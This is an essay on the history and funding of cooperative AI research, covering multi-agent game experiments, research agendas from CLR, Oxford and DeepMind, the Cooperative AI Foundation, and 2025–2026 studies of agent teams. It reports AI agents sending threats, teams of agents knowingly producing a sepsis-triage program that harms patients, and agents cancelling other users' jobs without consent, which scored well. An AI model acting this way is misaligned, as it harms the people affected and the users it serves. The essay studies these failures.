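In the first of two experimental games, Gathering, two agents collect apples, which are worth a point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. In the other game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a third agent. When one wolf catches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted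 together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger or when a wolf could share in it from further away.

When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Both games often had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted this difference. The extra capacity favoured the behaviour that was harder to learn, which in Gathering was aiming a beam at a moving rival rather than picking apples, and in Wolfpack was hunting together rather than alone.

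Surprisingly, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both of these games, whereas in the repeated farm game a longer expected future makes it worthwhile to hold back. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. The agents were very small networks playing two simple games, so the results are not enough to predict what today's systems would do. They are still a counterexample to the hope that more capable or more far-sighted agents will always cooperate more.

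### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Each agent in Gathering treated the other as part of its environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learning rule that takes into account that the other agent is also learning.

Write *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the two agents' expected returns, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for the adjustable numbers that determine their behaviour. The symbol ∇₁ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes as *θ*₁ changes, and ∇₂ does the same for *θ*₂. An ordinary or "naive" learner repeatedly takes a small step, of size *δ*, in the direction that most increases its own return:

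*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *δ* ∇₁*V*₁

LOLA adds one term:

*θ*₁ ← *θ*₁ + *δ* ∇₁*V*₁ + *δη* (∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂*V*₂

*η* is the size of the other agent's learning step. The factor ∇₂*V*₁ measures how agent 1's return changes when agent 2 changes its behaviour. The factor ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how a change in agent 1's behaviour alters what agent 2 learns next. Their product pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that teaches agent 2 to act in agent 1's favour. In a prisoner's dilemma, if agent 1 reciprocates cooperation, agent 2 gets a higher return by cooperating and learns to do so, which raises agent 1's return.

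Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent got −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which is almost constant defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. They played it with a probability of 81 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners.

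In another test each agent could use either rule. The table gives the average results per round, with agent A's figure first.

| | B learns naively | B uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns naively** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **A uses LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Each agent does better with LOLA whichever learning rule the other uses. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest therefore leads both agents to the rule that is best for both.

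In a game of collecting coloured coins, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, the cooperative choice. The figure fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer the other agent's parameters from its behaviour. LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return.

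Later researchers kept using this early work. *LOQA* (2024) is one of several successors to LOLA, *SocialJax* (2025) offers a suite of sequential social dilemmas for testing agents, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) relies on FairBot.

### Machines that cooperate with people

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms by having them play each other in repeated two-player games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The winner, S++, has a set of strategies and follows one whose predicted earnings meet its current target. It learned to cooperate with copies of itself, but S++ and human players cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People did not cooperate consistently with each other either.

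Crandall and colleagues then let the players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages were not binding, and sending them carried no penalty. In the final study, with 66 volunteers and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation both between people and between people and S#, the version of the algorithm that could send and use them. Two copies of S# did best. They nearly always kept up cooperation once it was working, and they usually did what they had said they would, while many people did neither.

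The interface hid whether a partner was human, which may have helped. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that studies have consistently found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people.

S# also sent significantly more threats than the human players did. In this work, threats were one way an algorithm might get its partner to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues did not study what happens when a threat fails and someone has to carry it out.

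### Safety researchers who started from extinction

None of this shows that anyone would have studied cooperation with catastrophes in mind. Foerster and colleagues warned of "disastrous outcomes" if artificial agents failed to learn reciprocity, but only in one sentence of their introduction. Two documents from 2020 provide better evidence.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (June 2020), Critch and Krueger examined 29 research directions for their potential to prevent human extinction. They argued that the safety literature had concentrated on one person or institution instructing one AI system. They reviewed five earlier research agendas and judged that four did not directly address systems that serve several parties.

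They thought this was a mistake even for someone who cares only about extinction. If a company learns to direct one very powerful system reliably, outsiders will want a share of the control, and the company's founders may disagree about how to use the system. The company will have reason to sell copies, and rivals will have reason to build their own. Before long, many parties will be directing many systems.

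The need for technical research now depends on how well people could manage the situation by ordinary means. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and a pessimist to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, in which competing trading algorithms played a part. Critch and Krueger left this question open and argued that it would be wise to prepare before finding out.

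Their last research direction draws on program equilibrium. AI systems that can inspect each other's code may come to trust each other, but people cannot publish the contents of their minds. A highly cooperative machine economy might therefore exclude people. Critch and Krueger suggested modelling a person as a program and looking for arrangements in which AI systems would have no incentive to replace that person.

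Critch worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and the centre took up the theme. In September 2020 its director, Stuart Russell, wrote in *Progress Report* that risks from interactions among independent AI systems were "understudied" and would form a significant part of the centre's future research. The centre planned to study programs that advertise checkable facts about themselves so that others can safely make agreements with them. It also had unusual reach because Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use.

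However, a plan is weaker evidence than a result, and only one of the report's 14 headline outputs, Critch's theorem about programs with limited resources, was mainly about cooperation between AI systems. CHAI's later publications would show how much of the plan it carried out, though the new foundation could have influenced those that appeared after 2021.

These safety researchers may also have had some contact with CLR, which held a workshop near San Francisco in 2019. But Critch's theorem began at MIRI, and a version was public by 2016, three years before CLR's agenda. The 18 people he thanks for long conversations that shaped the 2020 report do not include Jesse Clifton, the agenda's main author. Acknowledgements don't record every influence, but these fit the simpler explanation that people worried about extinction reached these questions independently.

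### Who paid

The works that name their supporters name public agencies, companies and other donors, not the Swiss funder or CLR.

| Work | Where it came from | Support named |
|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | Stanford, while the author was there from the Technion | None |
| Barasz and colleagues | MIRI workshop | US National Science Foundation, in part for one author |
| Leibo and colleagues | DeepMind | None from outside the company |
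| Foerster and colleagues | Oxford, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley | European Research Council, US National Institutes of Health, an Oxford–Google DeepMind scholarship, equipment from NVIDIA |
| Critch and Krueger | Berkeley and Montreal | None |
| Russell | CHAI | Gifts from organisations and individuals |

Crandall and colleagues worked at universities in four countries. One of them, Manuel Cebrian, had Australian government funding when he worked on an earlier experiment, *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014).

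The paper on sequential social dilemmas came entirely from DeepMind employees, and much of the work on LOLA took place at OpenAI. Both companies had commercial reasons to understand how learning agents affect each other, and neither needed a charity's grant to continue. Public funders were also paying for closely related work. If no foundation had appeared in 2021, researchers would still have had the methods, the test environments, and at least some of the same employers and grants.

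This is good evidence that such papers could appear without the foundation, but it does not show how many more would have followed without it. Estimating that would require a count of papers on mixed-motive settings by year and funding source, which a few well-known examples cannot replace. The examples do suggest that the subject was still a minority interest. In 2017, Foerster and colleagues wrote that most work on deep multi-agent learning dealt with either fully cooperative or purely competitive agents.

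### What was still missing

The people doing this research had no common name for it. They wrote about program equilibrium, social dilemmas, reciprocity, human–machine cooperation or delegation, and a student interested in one of these could easily have missed the others. Researchers began using "cooperative AI" as a shared label only in 2020, with the NeurIPS workshop and an agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues. There was also no foundation dedicated to the whole subject. A company could drop the topic when its priorities changed, and a research council might support one project without caring whether anyone continued it.

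The largest gap was in work on threats and failed bargaining between powerful systems. Most existing methods relied on some form of punishment to sustain cooperation. Tennenholtz's programs punish any program whose text differs from their own, and tit-for-tat answers defection with defection. A mistaken punishment loses players a few points in a game with apples or coins, but it could be catastrophic between states or companies with very powerful AI.

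CLR's 2019 agenda addressed this danger directly. Critch and Krueger discussed related problems, but none of their four research directions for many parties with many systems was mainly about extortion or failed negotiations. The four directions were outside oversight, respect for social contracts, protection against tampering, and equilibria that keep a place for people.

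## How the field got its agenda and its foundation

Between 2019 and 2021, two groups tried to turn this scattered research into a field. One was CLR, and the other formed around Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, and a team of researchers at DeepMind. Each group wrote a long research agenda, and by the end of 2021 members of both were writing papers and setting up a foundation together. Who wrote what and when is fairly clear, but it is much harder to establish who persuaded whom.

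### CLR's workshops and its agenda

CLR held three workshops in 2019. One in Berlin in March was for junior researchers, and one near London in November mixed junior and more experienced people. The third, "Preventing disvalue from AI", was held near San Francisco in May and is the most likely to have mattered outside CLR. Its 21 participants included people from DeepMind and OpenAI, and researchers from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe worked. According to CLR, participants said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, though guests tend to give their hosts generous ratings.

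One firmer sign of influence is a 2020 paper by Adrian Hutter, of Google in Zurich, on games between learning agents that are transparent to each other. Conversations at one of the workshops inspired it, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. CLR named the San Francisco participants' institutions but not the participants, so its review doesn't show whether any of Dafoe's future co-authors were there.

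The workshops also helped shape *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), which CLR counts as 2019 work although its website dates it January 2020. Jesse Clifton wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems, or between people using narrower but still powerful AI tools.

Much of the agenda starts from a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so both would do better to agree on a settlement that reflects how the fighting would probably have ended. The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational enemies might fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep an agreement, they may have secrets about their own strength, or they may want something they cannot divide.

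Clifton sets the third reason aside with an argument from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each of them. Country A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would do 20 worth of damage to each country. Fighting is then worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. If both trust a war simulator in which A wins 60 per cent of the time, they can let a single run decide who gets the territory. That is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both do better than by fighting, without dividing the territory. But the loser may refuse to hand it over, or the countries may never agree on the 60 per cent because each is hiding information. These are Fearon's other two reasons, and much of the agenda deals with them.

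Clifton also treats threats at length. Suppose two sides want the same prize, and each can bind itself in advance to do something destructive unless the other gives the prize up. Clifton models this as the game of Chicken. If neither side binds itself, both get 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both do, they both carry out their threats and each gets −10. In one equilibrium, each side binds itself at random one time in ten, so both do one time in a hundred, and each gets −0.1 on average.

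Both sides would do better with a more careful commitment, in which each binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other also refuses a particular split of the prize. If both name the same split, and it gives each of them more than the gamble would, neither side carries out its threat. Clifton points out that this fails if the two sides have different rules for choosing a split. The two farms had much the same problem once B wanted a bigger share of the water.

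The most unusual proposal in the agenda is the surrogate goal, an idea from Tobias Baumann, who was on CLR's board in 2021. To protect itself from threats, an agent credibly adopts an extra goal that it does not really care about and makes this goal slightly easier to threaten than its real ones. A rational threatener then targets the extra goal, and if it carries out the threat, the agent loses nothing that matters to it. Clifton also warned that this kind of research could backfire, because a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective.

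At the end of 2020 CLR announced a plan to "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners". It would publish examples of the research it wanted, finish software tools for experiments, and make grants for similar work by others. It was also considering a separate machine-learning laboratory and a university institute, and had already contacted several universities. CLR therefore intended to build its own field regardless of what happened at Oxford.

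### The agenda from Oxford and DeepMind

Dafoe came to the subject from the study of international conflict. At an effective altruism conference in 2017, he warned that AI could destabilise world politics and might pose existential risks. That July he finished the first draft of *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda on how societies should manage the technology. He also directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the Future of Humanity Institute. So he had his own reasons to worry about catastrophe well before CLR's workshops.

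Dafoe's agenda on cooperation, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), has eight authors, seven of whom had posts at DeepMind. One was Joel Leibo, who had led the research on the games Gathering and Wolfpack. The group had a first draft in August 2019 and released the paper in December 2020.

Dafoe and colleagues thought that AI researchers had spent too much effort on contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and so there is nothing to cooperate about. Such games are unusual. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 different games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common.

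To see what researchers studied, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems, then looked at which fields cited them. About 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. The gap is large, though the group acknowledged that the keywords are a rough measure.

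They divided the abilities that cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Many of their examples come from everyday life. A driver might let another car in only if the other driver could commit to continuing across the lanes instead of staying in front. Other examples are global, such as governments that agree to share medical supplies but face great pressure to keep them when a pandemic comes.

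| | Clifton | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation involving transformative AI | Help people and machines to improve their joint welfare |
| **Typical case** | One powerful AI system threatens another | Self-driving cars share a road, or governments prepare for a pandemic |
| **Main parts** | Strategy and governance, credibility, peaceful bargaining, present-day AI systems, people in the loop, foundations of rational choice | Understanding, communication, commitment, institutions |
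| **Threats** | A main subject of the parts on credibility and bargaining, and frequent elsewhere | Mostly in a section of about three pages on possible harms |
| **Agents' basic values** | Open to redesign, as with surrogate goals | Fixed |

The agendas have more in common than the table shows. Dafoe and colleagues also rely on Fearon, and they set aside indivisible prizes for the same reason Clifton does. Both agendas present Tennenholtz's kind of conditional commitment as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma.

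Dafoe and colleagues differ most from Clifton over what happens when everybody gets better at making threats. They accept that many abilities serve coercion as well as cooperation, but hypothesize that large and widely shared improvements in these abilities do more good than harm. One of their reasons is that gains in coercion tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay level with each other. They think this is most true of threats that only transfer wealth, but they extend it to destructive threats, arguing that leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other, whereas Clifton's preface uses the Cold War as an example of the danger.

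Each view is partly right in the Chicken game. Each side gains 1 from a one-sided threat in 9 per cent of cases and loses 1 in another 9 per cent, so these cases cancel out. The average loss of 0.1 comes entirely from the 1 per cent of cases in which both threats go ahead. How reassuring the hypothesis is therefore depends on how bad the worst case is, and people who give priority to preventing extreme suffering worry about the worst case more than almost anyone else.

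### Did either group get its ideas from the other?

Clifton cites Dafoe's *AI Governance* and writes that his own interests overlap with it. He also cites research by Leibo and by Edward Hughes, another of the DeepMind authors. Dafoe and colleagues do not cite Clifton, nor do they cite Baumann or Caspar Oesterheld, whose ideas Clifton had used. They do mention Critch and Krueger's report as a recent agenda from the AI safety community that deals partly with cooperation. Clifton's agenda was almost entirely about cooperation and had been public for nearly a year. Perhaps they did not know about it, or did not think it was close enough to their own subject.

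Neither agenda's acknowledgements name anyone who wrote the other. Clifton names 22 people who commented on drafts, and Dafoe and colleagues name 25 who gave advice. Only Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is on both lists.

The two groups had connections, though. Thore Graepel of DeepMind, a co-author of *Open Problems*, had written a 2018 paper with Baumann on getting learning agents to cooperate. Two people who commented on Clifton's drafts worked with members of the other group in 2020. János Kramár wrote a paper about the board game Diplomacy with Graepel and others, and Alexis Carlier wrote an essay with Dafoe that touched on cooperative AI. That same year, Stefan Torges of CLR was a lead author of a GovAI submission to the European Commission. Clifton also thanks David Krueger, which slightly weakens the case that Critch and Krueger came to the subject without contact with CLR.

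The dates are consistent with CLR having influenced Dafoe and colleagues, but don't show that it did. Dafoe and colleagues had a draft in August 2019, several months before Clifton published, so they cannot have started from his published agenda. But they finished that draft three months after people from DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute spent two and a half days at CLR's workshop. The best evidence would be the draft itself and the workshop's attendance list.

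Both groups most likely drew on the same older research. Dafoe was writing about coercion between states and did not need CLR to introduce him to Fearon's work. Leibo had published on social dilemmas in 2017. *Open Problems* would probably have appeared in much the same form if CLR had never existed.

Clifton's agenda, by contrast, would not have existed without suffering-focused people. CLR employed him, several sections grew out of earlier writings by CLR's staff and associates, and the preface gives s-risks as the reason for the work. Suffering-focused money was less essential, because by 2020 Open Philanthropy, which did not share CLR's priorities, was supporting both CLR's parent organisation and GovAI.

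### The name and the workshop

The name "Cooperative AI" came from Dafoe's side. From 4 June 2020, possible organisers of a workshop received a statement proposing a field by that name. Dafoe and colleagues later explained that they chose it because labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" leave out the purpose of the research. At the end of 2020, CLR was still describing the field it hoped to build as "bargaining in artificial learners". A year later it put "Cooperative AI" first in its list of research plans, evidently adopting a name that others were already using.

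The workshop took place at NeurIPS on 12 December 2020. The conference's listing, *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), names nine organisers. Four of them had written *Open Problems*: Dafoe, Graepel, Kate Larson and Yoram Bachrach. The others were Dario Amodei, who would soon lead the new company Anthropic; Vincent Conitzer of Duke University; the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and the computer scientist Sarit Kraus. None of the nine worked for CLR. Fearon gave one of the keynotes, according to the NeurIPS schedule.

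The accepted papers show CLR's influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* lists one by Oesterheld and Conitzer on safe Pareto improvements, a way of changing how agents play a game so that none of the people they represent ends up worse off. Oesterheld had developed some of the ideas while at CLR's predecessor. But the list also includes papers by Critch and Russell and by a team that had built a program to play Diplomacy, and the workshop did not depend on any one of these contributors.

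Suffering-focused money probably played no part either. GovAI, which helped organise the workshop, thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council for supporting GovAI in 2020. The Swiss funder first appeared among its supporters in the next annual report. Around the time of the workshop, CLR wrote that it had begun advising the Swiss funder but had not yet recommended any grants. By then Dafoe's group had an agenda, a name and a conference workshop.

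### Fifteen million dollars

On 4 May 2021 *Nature* published a commentary by Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield, Horvitz, Larson and Graepel. In the opening, which The Living Library's *Cooperative AI* reprints, they complain of a "methodological individualism" in AI research. According to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where Larson teaches, they wanted more research on cooperative games, norms, and tools that help people cooperate.

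The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. An early web page of the foundation described it as a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Swiss funder. The page named five prospective trustees: Dafoe, Horvitz, Hadfield, Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. The first four had organised the workshop together, and Donnelly was the funder's president.

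The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* lists three decisions that the funder made "based in part on our recommendations": the $15 million commitment, a $3 million grant to Carnegie Mellon University, and an investment in Anthropic. Amodei, who led Anthropic, was therefore a trustee of one organisation that the funder supported and the head of another. By the end of 2021 the funder was also supporting GovAI, which Dafoe had founded. These connections show how small the group of people involved was, though none of them suggests anything improper.

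"In part" could mean anything from a second opinion to the whole case for a grant. CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it admitted that it had not investigated causes systematically and had usually looked into opportunities it heard about through its existing network. This is consistent with Dafoe or a mutual acquaintance bringing the plan for a foundation to CLR, whose staff then assessed it. It is almost as consistent with CLR approaching Dafoe because it wanted to build a field. The date and author of the first written proposal for the foundation would show which happened.

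CLR's role after the funder's decision is clearer. Three of its staff formed a team to set up the foundation. Lewis Hammond, an Oxford doctoral student who had held a CLR summer fellowship in 2021, then joined them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* listed him as the contact for enquiries. At the start of 2022, CLR's operations staff were still looking for a long-term way to run the foundation. So in its early months the foundation depended on CLR for everyday work as well as for advice to its funder.

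However, the foundation's programme closely followed Dafoe's. Its mission was to support research that would improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all humanity. Dafoe and colleagues had used the same phrase in *Open Problems*, where they also stated a concern for human welfare in general. If CLR had written the mission alone, it would presumably have included bargaining failures and threats.

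CLR's own plans are easier to recognise in the grant to Carnegie Mellon. The $3 million was for Conitzer's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents. CLR had been looking for a university to host an institute, possibly on decision theory and AI, and Conitzer had already written a paper with Oesterheld on an idea that came partly from CLR's predecessor. The new foundation added $500,000, which it described as its first major grant. The foundation's own money came from the Swiss funder, so the laboratory in effect had a single backer.

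The two lines of work had clearly met by November 2021. By then Dafoe and Clifton had also co-written a paper with four others on how disagreements about what is fair make it harder for AI systems to cooperate.

### Two claims of credit

GovAI and CLR have both claimed some credit for the foundation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web page about the paper, GovAI wrote that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation", and it repeated this almost word for word in its annual report for 2021. CLR reported that it had "helped set up" both the foundation and the laboratory.

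Both claims can be true, because the foundation needed an idea, respected people to lead it, money, and someone to do the paperwork. "Resulted in" means the paper was a cause of the foundation, but not necessarily the only one. "Helped set up" is a weaker claim, and it would be true even if other people could easily have done the same work.

The two organisations' omissions are more misleading than their claims. GovAI does not mention who paid for the foundation or who advised them, so a reader could easily imagine that a good paper attracted $15 million from a stranger. In the same annual report, GovAI's acting director thanks the Swiss funder for supporting GovAI without adding that it also backed the foundation. CLR does not mention *Open Problems* or the 2020 workshop when it reports its success, so a reader of only its two annual reviews might conclude that its plan to build a field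 had simply worked.

Without the paper, CLR and the funder would probably still have paid for something, because they already wanted more research on bargaining between AI systems and CLR was considering a laboratory and an institute. The result might have looked more like the group at Carnegie Mellon, with a narrower subject and without Horvitz or Hadfield on its board. The paper and the workshop gave the funder a broad programme and well-known people who had already worked together.

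Without the funder, Dafoe's group would still have had the paper, the name, the workshop and very likely a commentary in *Nature*, but not this foundation in May 2021. Suffering-focused money was therefore necessary for the foundation as it came about. It is less clear that the advisers were necessary, at least if only they had been absent. The funder's board had close ties to CLR and might have approved the $15 million without a formal recommendation, and other people could have registered the charity and hired its staff, though perhaps more slowly. The advisers probably mattered more at Carnegie Mellon, where the money went to a researcher whose work already overlapped with theirs.

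## Whether the field would have grown without them

The foundation needed the Swiss money, but research on cooperation between AI systems may not have needed the foundation. The argument that the field would have grown anyway has four steps:

1. By 2021 the methods existed, and many researchers knew how to use them.
2. AI companies had their own reasons to study how agents interact.
3. From about 2023, developers built agents on language models and set several of them to work together, so failures of cooperation became a practical problem.
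4. Once the problem was practical, other funders would have paid for research on it.

All four are at least partly true. They give good reason to think that someone would have studied agents that share tasks and resources, but much less reason to think that anyone would have studied extortion between powerful AI systems.

### Old ideas and cheap experiments

The ideas were already available. In 2026 the foundation and several larger funders invited proposals on the safety of interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda for that call, lists 13 earlier works it builds on, the oldest from 1986. Eight came out before the foundation existed, and only one of those, Clifton's agenda, came from suffering-focused researchers.

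Allan Dafoe has given a more general reason to expect research to follow once what it needs is available. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, he pointed out that the basic insights behind neural networks had little effect for a long time because computing was too expensive. Once computing is cheap, he argued, any doctoral student can experiment, so a breakthrough is unlikely to take much longer. By 2021, a university could easily afford to train two small agents to collect apples.

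Neural networks brought large rewards to anyone who made them work, but a way for an AI system to resist extortion would have earned its inventor very little in 2021, when hardly any AI system controlled something worth extorting. Cheap experiments make it likely that researchers will solve the problems they care about, but they don't show whether researchers would have cared about this one without suffering-focused funders.

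### What companies want from teams of agents

Companies have a more direct interest, because they sell AI systems that increasingly have to work with each other. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents. In their example, an agent asked for a financial report has a second agent find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, although none of the four could have written the report alone.

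Tomašev and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to grow because the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists that pass work to each other. The network might then become generally capable without anyone noticing, since developers mostly test one agent at a time. They would keep the agents in controlled markets with four layers of protection: market rules, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation.

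Anthropic has supported experiments on a related problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team of copies. In one test, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend an average of at most $1,000 per patient.

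The agents had to choose between safety and savings. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

Teams of nine, with one manager and eight programmers, made much worse choices for the patients than a single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. Programmers tended to stay within their own part of the task, even when they saw that the finished program would do harm. Across the five models tested, three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap: whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it. The most reliable remedy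 combined a written safety specification with one agent in charge of the whole system's safety.

The same model showed a gap of only 3 points when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Companies therefore can't assume that a team that tests as safe on one task will be safe on another, which gives them a continuing reason to pay for this research.

However, all nine agents had the same goals, so this was not a mixed-motive setting. The remedy also requires someone with authority over the whole team. A business can put one of its own agents in charge of safety, but nobody can do that for the agents of two rival companies, let alone two hostile states. Companies' commercial interest in teamwork is therefore weak evidence that they would have studied conflict.

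### Agents that work for different people

Language-model agents have also begun to create mixed-motive problems in everyday tasks. For example, several researchers' agents may share a computing budget, or several friends' assistants may add to one food order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups where each person had their own agent with groups where one agent served everybody.

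In one set of tests, 4 to 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight and a shared budget too small to run them all. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Using a separate agent for each researcher achieved 30 per cent, or 7 per cent if the agents could not message each other.

As with the two farms on one aquifer, greed was part of the problem, but many agents in the larger groups also did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents that could exchange messages, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a company that measured only total output would have little reason to discourage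 it.

Other failures were easy to fix. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, each urgent patient's agent had to find a slot in time and get the displaced patient another appointment. Claude Opus 5 agents did both in 70.5 per cent of cases, compared with 84.3 per cent for a single agent. After Paliskara and colleagues told the separate agents to insist on same-day visits, use information from other callers and book before ending the call, they succeeded in 95.3 per cent. A clinic would pay for that improvement, and a software company could supply it without help from a charity.

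Copies of the same model cause another kind of problem because they tend to react alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received a shared warning kept avoiding the emptier of two roads, even though journeys on the other were long. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups left useful capacity idle, and that giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. Anyone who runs many copies of one model has reason to want such problems solved, whatever they think about suffering in the far future.

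The three papers from company staff or company-backed researchers all have some link to the foundation, mainly through its 2025 report on multi-agent risks.

| Work | Staff or support | Link to the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Google DeepMind staff | Cite the report, which two of the five authors had helped to write |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows Program | Cite the report and earlier papers by Dafoe's group |
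| Paliskara and colleagues | Anthropic Fellows Program | Cite the report and a set of cooperation tests co-written by Vincent Conitzer, whose laboratory the Swiss funder supports |

The two Anthropic-backed papers probably did not depend on the foundation. Srinivasan and colleagues took their tasks from a paper that all four had helped write, and drew their main idea from older research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Paliskara and colleagues cite the foundation's report when they warn of catastrophic risk, but their experiments do not rely on it. The Swiss funder's investment in Anthropic is not evidence that the funder influenced the research.

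The connection to Google DeepMind is harder to judge. Matija Franklin and Sébastien Krier worked on the foundation's report before *Distributional AGI Safety* came out. They may have taken ideas from one to the other, or the foundation may have approached them because they already knew the subject.

Andrew Critch expected this kind of growth before the foundation existed. In a late 2020 essay, he rated multi-agent reinforcement learning as moderately neglected and predicted that it would no longer be neglected by 2030. Research on interacting agents has since grown, although much of the recent work tests already trained language models instead of training agents together. Critch also thought multi-agent reinforcement learning would do little to prevent human extinction, so he was not predicting that the neglected safety problems would be solved without deliberate effort.

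His forecast supports the view that the field was going to grow, but he may have assumed that new funders would appear. Counting papers since 2021 cannot measure the foundation's success either, because the spread of language-model agents would have raised the number anyway.

### Ten million dollars for multi-agent safety

On 11 June 2026, five organisations announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of large groups of agents. They were Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, the American research funder Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) sets out four priorities:

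- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic places to study groups of agents, such as simulated marketplaces.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups gain abilities, become unstable or fail in ways that tests of one agent would miss.
- **Agent infrastructure:** how agents prove who they are, earn a reputation and make binding commitments.
- **Oversight and control:** how people can monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

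Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for more ambitious projects, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Schmidt Sciences ran the process, with decisions due in autumn 2026. The partners announced a total of $10 million but not each one's share. Some of the money may therefore be the foundation's own, and so may have come originally from the Swiss funder.

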